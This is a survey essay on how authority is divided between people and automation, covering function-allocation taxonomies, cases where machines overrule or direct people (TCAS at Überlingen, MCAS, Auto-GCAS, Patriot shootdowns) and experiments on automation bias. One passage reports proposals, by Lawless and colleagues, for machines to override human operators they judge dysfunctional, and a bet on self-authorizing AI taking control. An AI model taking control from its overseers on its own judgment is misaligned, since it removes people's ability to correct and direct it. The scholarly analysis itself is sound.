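Fitts's list, the ten levels and the four stages all describe who performs a task after somebody, usually a designer or an operator, has decided what needs doing. A satellite navigator and a dispatch program both gather traffic data, analyse it and select a single option, and a person does the driving. An analyst using the four-stage model could reasonably give them the same profile. That profile would not show that the driver can lose work for refusing the dispatch program's choice but not the navigator's.

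The analyst could instead rate the assignment of trips. The program would then be at level 7, because it assigns a trip and informs the driver afterwards. This rating is more accurate, but it treats the driver only as someone who receives information. The scale cannot record that the message obliges the driver to go somewhere.

The scale can be reversed. At a reversed level 5, a person would carry out his own plan only if the software approved, as when a warehouse worker must wait for a scheduling system to approve a break. At a reversed level 6, the software would have a limited time to stop him. These reversed levels make sense, so the scale does not rule out machine direction in principle. But it would still measure only who decides and who acts, not what happens to a worker who takes the break anyway.

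The HAVEit team came closer by distinguishing the authority to control the car from the authority to change how control is divided. Their car could only propose most changes, which the driver could decline, but it could start handing back the driving if it detected that he was drowsy or distracted. A machine with the authority to change the division assigns work to a person in a modest sense, but that work is part of a task they already share, and the car cannot decide where the driver should go.

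Robotics researchers have built systems that do something similar. Johnson and colleagues mention one, by Robin Murphy, meant to get a person to take over tasks when a robot failed. They group it with schemes that focus on assigning tasks and the authority to act. The person in such a system responds to a prompt from the machine, even if everyone involved would call him its supervisor.

Recent surveys of the field treat software that assigns work to people as a technical detail. In *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, Begum and Aqlan (2025) mapped 149 papers and analysed 17 closely. They found five themes: coordination, trust, approaches to allocation, design frameworks and human safety. The right to assign work was not one of them. But under design frameworks they list an "autonomous manager", developed for surveillance work and tested in simulation, which redistributes tasks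 according to people's workload and performance. Another framework uses models of trust and workload to decide who does what from moment to moment. Both let software allocate work to people, and Begum and Aqlan present both as ways to balance workload.

The review's search terms covered human-machine teaming and task allocation, so it would have missed most research on software that manages employees. It is therefore weak evidence of what scholars in general have studied, but better evidence of the habits of this field, where researchers can study a program that assigns people's tasks without asking whether it has become their manager. One likely reason, identified in Palanque's *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, is that teaming research has mostly considered one automated system with one operator. With only one operator, the question of how a machine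 distributes work among people hardly comes up.

For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers. They sorted them into six categories and 21 subcategories, and marked each as human-led, robot-led, shared or some combination. They matched human-led work to levels 1 to 4 of the Sheridan scale, shared work to levels 5 and 6, and robot-led work to levels 7 to 10.

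"Robot-led" mostly means that the robot performs the function, not that it directs people. A robot that reports its battery level, announces a change of mode or puts itself into a safe state counts as robot-led, even though it isn't directing anyone. A system that selects one action for a person to carry out is at level 4, which counts as human-led, so that label could cover a soldier who goes wherever his headset directs him.

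Machine direction would fall under control and coordination, which Mavridou and colleagues mark as human-led and shared but not robot-led. Their table is not entirely consistent, since two of the category's subcategories, the division of responsibilities and coordination among several agents, do have a robot-led mark. The category itself lacks one largely because it is defined as the ability of *human operators* to configure and control the robot and to settle who is responsible for what. The requirements come from existing standards and research, so the table reflects what the writers of those sources wanted from robots and is not evidence that robots could not lead.

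Parts of a supervisor's job appear elsewhere in the taxonomy. Nine requirements concern monitoring human performance, one of which requires an autonomous teammate to monitor what its human teammates do and how well they do it. The largest category, communication and decision support, has 100 requirements, and its definition includes information "whose nature compels or directs human responses". The taxonomy would therefore classify a robot's instruction to a person as communication, but a person's instruction to a robot as control.

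Mavridou and colleagues interviewed five specialists, who challenged the assumption that control flows mainly from human to robot. They described situations, especially under time pressure or after an error, in which a robot has to guide a person or temporarily override what the person is doing.

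## When a machine may overrule a person

For more than thirty years, aviation engineers have held to the rule that a human must have final authority over the automation. A robot that overrides a person breaks this rule, even if it does so briefly and for good reason. The rule is part of human-centred automation, an approach that Billings (1991) set out for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*.

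### The rule of final authority

*Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006) lists the principles of human-centered automation as Billings and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) later formulated them. Under these principles, the human must be in command because the human bears ultimate responsibility for safety. To command effectively, the human must be involved, and to be involved, the human must be informed.

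The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, gives as a second reason that automation can fail. Inagaki (2018), in *人間中心の自動化* ("Human-Centred Automation"), adds that a pilot who must act at once to prevent an accident has no time to ask anyone's permission. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, still insists that pilots must be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly.

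Pilots also correct many failures that never appear in accident statistics. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett says that just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots cannot resolve, but that this figure excludes the countless times they succeed.

Inagaki's list includes the principle that automated systems must be able to monitor the human operator. This complicates the other principles because the list does not say what a system may do when it detects a mistake. If the system may only warn the operator, the operator stays in command, but the mistake may still kill someone.

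Inagaki argues that whether a machine may overrule a person should depend on who is operating it and how much time is left. An airline pilot trains continually, and a cockpit warning of another aircraft typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. A car driver may not understand the car's systems at all and gets a few seconds at most. Japanese researchers examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. That figure overstates how often drivers fail to react, because those who reacted in time had no collision and are not in the data. But it does show that a warning alone would not have helped some of the drivers who crashed.

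Professionals misjudge emergencies too. Past a certain speed on the runway, a crew that loses an engine should continue the take-off, because the aircraft can no longer stop in time. One analysis covered accidents from 1959 to 1990 in which aircraft overran the runway after a rejected take-off. In 58% of them, the crew had wrongly braked above that speed.

### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) challenge the rule most directly in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They defend machine-initiated *trading of authority*, a handover of a task during operation that the machine starts without asking. The human is not in command while the handover lasts. They argue that such trading may be indispensable for safety, even within human-centred automation.

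Their model begins with a driver who fails to do something necessary. The car ahead brakes hard, so the situation is unsafe, and the driver does nothing. The computer first has to recognise the danger, which it does with some probability below 1. It then checks whether the driver is braking, and it can be wrong about that as well. If it concludes that the situation is unsafe and the driver is not acting, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. After a warning, the driver may or may not respond. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the chances of preventing the accident are:

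with a warning: P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver acts on the warning)

with automatic braking: P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

Suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of cases in which the driver fails to act, and 60% of drivers respond to a warning in time. With these invented figures, a warning prevents about 56% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents about 94%.

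This result follows from Inagaki and Sheridan's assumption that the brakes work properly whenever the computer applies them. That assumption makes the second formula the same as the first without its last term, so automatic braking could not have come out worse. The case for letting the computer take over therefore depends on what happens when it is wrong, and they concede that acting is then riskier than warning. The two responses produce false alarms equally often, but a false warning annoys the driver, while sudden braking on a clear road may get the car hit from behind.

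The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but this gives the driver less time to respond to a warning. The delay affects automatic braking less, so the need for certainty is a reason to let the machine act.

The second half of the model concerns a driver who is about to do something wrong, such as moving into the path of a faster car. The computer uses signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror to infer that the driver intends to change lanes, then checks the next lane. It can warn the driver or use one of two kinds of protection. Under *soft protection* the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Under *hard protection* the car ignores the steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents in the model, but it does the most harm when the computer misjudges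 the traffic, because it blocks a safe lane change.

Inagaki and two colleagues had already compared these responses in a driving simulator in which the computer made no errors. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. They propose soft protection as a compromise because it lets the driver take back authority.

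The law has been an obstacle to letting a car overrule its driver. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", though an amendment in force since 2016 accepts assistance systems that meet international vehicle regulations or that the driver can override or switch off. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) reports that Japanese regulators also feared drivers would stop paying attention if automatic braking always prevented a crash, so manufacturers designed it to soften collisions instead of preventing them. Inagaki thought this fear was exaggerated for emergency systems, because a driver who relies on cruise control gains time to relax, but nobody gains anything useful from relying on a system that works for three seconds just before a crash. Automatic emergency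 braking has since become compulsory on new cars in the European Union.

### What a takeover is worth

Inagaki and Sheridan compare probabilities and describe the harm of errors in words, without giving it a value. A simple rule can put the two together. It is an illustration and not part of their model. The machine should take over when

p(m − h)L > (1 − p)c

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, m the chance that the machine prevents the accident, h the chance that the human does, L the loss if the accident happens, and c the loss from a needless takeover. The left side is the expected loss that the takeover prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from taking over when nothing was wrong.

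With m = 0.95, h = 0.5, L = 1000 and c = 20, suppose the probability p that the alarm is true is 60%. The expected benefit of taking over is 0.6 × 0.45 × 1000 = 270 and the expected cost is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the machine should take over. If p is only 2%, the benefit falls to 9 and the cost rises to 19.6, so the machine should leave the person alone. With these values, the machine should take over only when p is above about 4%.

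The value of p depends on how common the danger is as well as how good the detector is. A detector might catch 99% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, about 9% of its alarms are true and takeover is worthwhile. If one in ten thousand is dangerous, only about 1% are true and takeover does more harm than good.

A machine can overrule a person in three ways. It can *order* the person to do something, *block* what the person is trying to do, as hard protection does, or *act* in the person's place, as automatic brakes do. The rule covers only whether the machine replaces the person or leaves them alone. Only an order directs a person. Blocking and acting are forms of control that don't need the person's cooperation and could work even if a driver were asleep.

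### An order at Überlingen

On the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian charter flight and a DHL cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while maintenance work limited his equipment. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend. Pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds.

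As CASTAC recounts, the controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the crash and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, despite a hesitant objection from its lowest-ranked member, while the DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

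The Russian pilots had studied TCAS on paper but had never practised with it in a simulator. In an interview after the accident, a Russian pilot with the same training said that a human voice sounds intense and a machine's sounds robotic, so a pilot would naturally obey the voice that seems more concerned. The German accident investigators also found that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had not broken a clear rule. In 2003, ICAO revised its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

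The revised rule is needed because each TCAS instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own, not because TCAS instructions are always better than a controller's. A crew that relies on its own judgement, however sensible, can make the other crew's correct manoeuvre fatal, and neither crew has time to find out what the other is doing. In the illustrative rule, m depends on both crews complying.

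TCAS thus has something close to practical authority. Its instruction takes precedence over an air traffic controller's, and pilots have a duty to follow it without first checking that it is right. People wrote this rule and can repeal it, and the authority covers only one climb or descent lasting less than a minute. But during that time the machine decides the maneuver and the pilot carries it out, so knowing who is flying the aircraft is not enough to tell who made the decision.

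### Acting in the pilot's place

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of where it is. In an analysis of such accidents among commercial jets from 1987 to 1996, 38% involved a late warning or an improper response by the pilot. Better terrain maps can provide earlier warnings, but a pilot may still fail to respond properly.

Inagaki describes Auto-GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft. When the system predicts a collision with the ground, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard, it takes control, flies the recovery and hands the aircraft back once the danger has passed. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving several pilots, including some who had blacked out under high acceleration.

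Auto-GCAS is nearly the ideal case for takeover. An unconscious pilot has no chance of averting the crash, so h is zero, and the crash would cause the loss of a life and an aircraft. The system intervenes at almost the last moment, which keeps p high, and a needless intervention usually means a few seconds of unwanted climb. A conscious pilot who disagrees can override it. Auto-GCAS steps in when the pilot has failed to act far more often than it acts against his wishes, which fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture about what people accept.

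The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when c is large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar sequence. The two accidents killed 346 people.

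Formally, the pilots kept final authority. They could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, and they could cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. But before the first crash Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had never heard of the system, which started again after each correction. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and did cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after they restored the power. Both crews had more authority than ability, contrary to the HAVEit team's rule that authority should not exceed ability.

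Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds, in which case a needless takeover would have done little harm. In the accidents, it did as much harm as the disaster that a takeover is meant to prevent. If c in the earlier example rises from 20 to 1000, an alarm with a 60% chance of being true no longer justifies intervention, because the expected harm of 400 exceeds the expected benefit of 270. Boeing's redesign reduced both the error in p and the size of c. MCAS now compares the two sensors, activates only once each time they show a high nose, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

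### A takeover that never came

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car did too little to prevent the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo running Uber's software with a human operator at the wheel, struck a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. William Lawless, a researcher at Paine College in Georgia, summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022).

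| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification, including vehicle, bicycle and unknown |
| 1.2 | It identifies a bicycle and an unavoidable hazard, and suppresses any action for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
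| 0.02 | The operator takes control |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier track, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber had added a one-second pause before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. By the end of the pause, stopping would have required harder braking than the design allowed.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it because, according to the 2022 paper, the Volvo's radar used the same frequency as Uber's. In *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (2019), Lawless wrote that Uber's engineers had disconnected the brakes to improve the ride. The radar conflict probably explains why Uber disabled Volvo's system, and the wish for a smoother ride explains why Uber's own software held back from emergency braking.

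Both decisions made sense only if the operator was watching the road. If h is high, automatic braking adds little and false alarms are mostly a nuisance. But the operator was looking at her phone, and the car's display had not prompted her to do anything for almost twenty minutes. Uber had kept her in command, in the sense used in the aviation principles, but had not kept her involved or informed. The NTSB criticised the company for not checking whether its operators were paying attention.

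Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, thought the car had "performed appropriately" and had failed mainly by not passing its information to the operator. The timeline does not fit that verdict well, because for most of those seconds the software had not identified the object. It could still have sent an early message such as "object ahead, cannot identify", which would have been useful to an operator who had time to look up.

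### Conflicts over who has control

A takeover can also go wrong when the person does not notice it. Mavridou and colleagues expect handover quality to matter more as robots become more autonomous, because the person will be further removed from active control when a handover happens.

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines authority over something, such as the steering, as being able to control it at another party's expense. The paper distinguishes three strengths of authority. A party with *access* may use the steering. A party with *pre-emptability* may take the steering from the other whenever it needs to. A party with a *control guarantee* has control that the other cannot take back. If a person and a machine both have pre-emptability, they can take the steering from each other indefinitely.

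One experiment created a conflict between a ground robot and its human operators. Thirteen people operated the robot remotely to identify a target. In the middle of the task, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, and the robot started back to base on its own. Three signs on the screen showed the change, but nine of the thirteen missed them because they were staring at the camera view. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return to base. Psychologists call this narrowing of attention *attentional tunnelling*.

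Extra alarms do little to help someone in that state. In a second experiment with eleven people, the software removed the camera view for four seconds and displayed a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine people gave control back immediately. The other two said they had understood the message but judged that the battery would last long enough for them to finish.

These experiments were small and used a slow robot, in conditions very different from those in a cockpit. But Tessier and Dehais cite flight-simulator studies with a similar pattern, in which people caught up in a conflict with the aircraft's systems missed visual and auditory alarms. Their remedy is also a subtle form of influence. The software removed what the operators were looking at, and most of them then made the decision its designers wanted, although it had not ordered them to let go, blocked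 their commands or driven the robot for them. The two who refused could do so because they still had the controls, but Tessier and Dehais also suggest research on "subliminal" guidance, which a person could hardly refuse.

### Operators who should not be in control

In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The automation did what the person in command told it to do, as the final-authority rule requires.

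In *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (2020), Lawless recalls a proposal to authorise machines to override "dysfunctional human operators". Lawless and colleagues reason that a machine trained as part of a team learns what its human teammate is supposed to do, so it can tell when that person is failing to do it. They would let a train take over from a driver who reaches an unsafe speed, an airliner from a suicidal co-pilot and a fighter jet from an unconscious pilot, but only if people had chosen to permit it.

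In *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams* (2024), Lawless adds the case of an F-35 that flew on for about 60 miles in 2023 after its pilot ejected, a weaker example because nobody was left in the aircraft to overrule. Lawless and his colleague Ranjeev Mittu disagreed about how soon machines would go further. In *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* (2019), a column built around a bet, Lawless bet that such a system would take control, and Mittu bet against him.

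The three cases in the 2019 article need different powers. A speed limit is easy for a machine to check, and an unconscious pilot does not resist. A suicidal pilot is conscious, skilled and extremely rare. Suppose that one flight in a hundred million has such a pilot, and that a very good detector raises a false alarm on one flight in a million. The machine would then take control from about a hundred innocent crews for every suicidal pilot. That could be worthwhile only if a wrongful takeover did less than about a hundredth of the harm of a crash. The machine might mistake a steep descent after a loss of cabin pressure for a suicide attempt, and stopping that descent would be dangerous.

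The philosopher Patrick Lin objected in Gizmodo that automation could prevent a crash like Germanwings only if it controlled every part of the flight and nobody could reach an override button. This goes too far, since automation could block a descent into a mountain and leave everything else to the crew. But Lin is right about the override, because a pilot who intends to crash will push harder against soft protection or switch it off. Soft protection is enough for a distracted pilot, while stopping a deliberate crash requires hard protection that the pilot can't override. A crew facing a faulty sensor, however, needs to be able to override the system. The evening before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same trouble in the same aircraft, and they landed safely because they could still cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using.

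## How advice turns into orders, and how readily people comply

Most software that shapes decisions at work only recommends an option, and a person formally decides in every case whether to accept it. That person may still end up doing whatever the software recommends. This tends to happen when the software is usually right, when time is short, when the software has already prepared the recommended action, and when people have to justify refusing a recommendation but not accepting one.

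Suppose a bank clerk has ninety seconds to review each loan application that software has marked "reject". She presses a key to agree, but has to write a paragraph for her manager if she disagrees. If she grants a loan against the software's advice and the borrower defaults, the file shows that the decision was hers. If she turns away a good customer, nobody will find out. No rule obliges her to agree, but after a few months she may overrule the software so rarely that the bank would get almost the same results without her. The software then directs her, because its output normally determines what she does.

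### Why it makes sense to defer

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a person answers it correctly 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a case that fools one of them is no more likely than any other to fool the other. Over 1,000 cases, the results would on average be:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
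| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

The machine and the person disagree in 230 of the 1,000 cases, and the machine is right in 190 of those, or about 83%. Someone who knows only that the two disagree should therefore go with the machine. Always following the machine gives 950 right answers, compared with 800 for always following the person and 875 for tossing a coin whenever they disagree.

A person who always defers to the machine contributes nothing, because the machine alone would have got the same 950 of 1,000 cases right. She had the correct answer in 40 of the 50 cases the machine got wrong, but gave it up each time. If she could tell in which disagreements she was right, the two of them together would get 990 right.

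She doesn't need to be that good to help, but she does have to be selective. Let *h* be the share of the machine's errors that she overrules when she has the right answer, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she overrules when she has the wrong one. The change in the number of right answers is

40*h* − 190*f*

so she improves the result only if *h* is more than 4.75 times *f*. If she overrules the machine in 70% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right, she gains 28 right answers and loses 19, for a total of 959. If the 10% rises to 20%, she loses 38 and the total falls to 940, which is worse than if she had stayed at home.

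A more accurate machine is harder for a person to improve on. If it is right 99% of the time, it is right in 96% of the disagreements, and *h* has to be almost 25 times *f*. The person also gets less practice at spotting errors, because the machine makes only ten in a thousand cases.

Assuming that the person and the machine make independent errors may overstate how useful the person is. If the same blurred image misleads both, they will agree on more wrong answers, and their agreement will give her false confidence. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants for self-diagnosis, cites a study which found that when an AI recommendation matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake.

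Experts are not always selective enough about a good machine's advice to benefit from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied radiologists, who might add to the software's predictions because they can know things about a patient that it does not. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without AI predictions and background information on the patient. The AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

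In a more recent experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. Under this policy, people don't review cases in which they would do best to defer to the AI, and the AI's confidence determines which cases reach them.

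### Automation bias in experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. The best-known experiment on both is by the American psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who published it in 1999. What appears to be the same experiment is the first study in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

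Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond and how. The experimenters warned these students that the aid made mistakes, but said the other instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed to flag six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.9 of these, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

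The students did not follow the aid out of blind faith. On average they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. But automation bias only reduced the aid's benefit, since students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

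People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both mistakes in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

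Participants who received a recommendation changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People were also more likely to switch in the harder rounds, which fits the idea that pressure encourages deference. Whether people deferred more to a human or an AI depended on how the survey described the adviser. They switched most often for a human if the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but more often for an AI if it was described as still in testing.

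These figures measure reliance more than bias, because some of the advice was correct and participants were then right to change their answers. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, so many had good reason to take advice.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looks at wrong advice separately. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. In both groups, algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias.

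Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point selects its students as well as training them, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did were not tired, under fire or answerable to a commander for the result.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement of whether the percentage was above or below a 25% threshold to match the AI's. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure did not make the specialists accept wrong advice more often, but it did seem to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

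The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. This rate is not directly comparable with the 65% in Skitka's study, which is the share of wrong instructions that students followed. A low rate of automation bias may therefore partly reflect an accurate machine, because people have few chances to make the error when the advice is usually right.

A prepared default also affects whether people comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. The bank clerk who has to write a paragraph to disagree also faces extra effort.

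The same report describes a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own beliefs. This effect is harder to guard against than a wrong instruction that a gauge contradicts, because a writer whose own opinion has changed will not see a reason to resist the suggestion.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is an air and missile defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

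On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery's crew. The classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The system also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

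The computer had only classified an object, but the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an object with that classification. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they believed they could die if they waited. They also had little other information, because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

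Accounts differ on who fired the missile. The British summary says the crew launched it, while Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says the battery was in automatic mode and would fire unless someone overrode it. The distinction matters in law and in determining the system's level of automation. It probably mattered less inside the control station, where the crew had no good reason to doubt the classification and very little time to check it. Scharre, speaking to Breaking Defense about such systems in general, said an inattentive or complacent operator provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

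After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. When electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare. But with the system in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire by itself, and one did. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

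The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign, by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

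The simple case for deferring to the machine fails at that ratio. Suppose the machine that is right 95% of the time classifies an object as an enemy, while the person who is right 80% of the time classifies it as a friend. If enemies and friends are equally common, the object is an enemy about 83% of the time. If there are 4,000 friends for every enemy, it is an enemy only about 0.1% of the time, and even when the machine and the person both classify an object as an enemy, they are right only about 2% of the time.

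When this machine and the person disagree, the machine is still right 83% of the time, but in almost all of those cases it has correctly recognised a friend that the person mistook for an enemy. A crew could therefore learn from long experience that the machine is usually right, and be badly wrong to trust it on the rare alarm that leads to a launch. Patriot must have been far more accurate than this invented machine, or its crews would have seen false alarms all day. But as the Defense Science Board pointed out, Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

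Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. He argues that when a crew lacks adequate training, an automated system is in effect fully automated, whoever is at the controls. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The rule restored human authority largely by taking Patriot out of combat because, as Hawley notes, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking authorisation to be practical.

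Overruling a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Instructions from robots and AI supervisors

Other experiments test what happens when a machine assigns people work or tells them where to go. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people assemble Lego kits with a human assistant and a robot that could fetch parts but not build. Each participant worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the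 third, the robot assigned everything.

The robot took 30 seconds to plan the work, while participants who assigned all the tasks themselves spent an average of 315 seconds on it. The team assembled the kits faster under the robot's plan, in 520 seconds instead of 582. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything, although the researchers had expected them to like partial control best.

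One participant found planning for three workers "a headache", and another liked that the robot's plan left no room for the team leader's ego. A dissenter wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some participants wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

In a second experiment, a human colleague took the robot's place. The colleague pretended to draw up the schedule with pen and paper, but the same software produced it. Participants felt this colleague liked, appreciated and understood them more than the robot did. But giving the robot more say over the work improved people's opinion of the robot more than giving the colleague the same say improved their opinion of the colleague.

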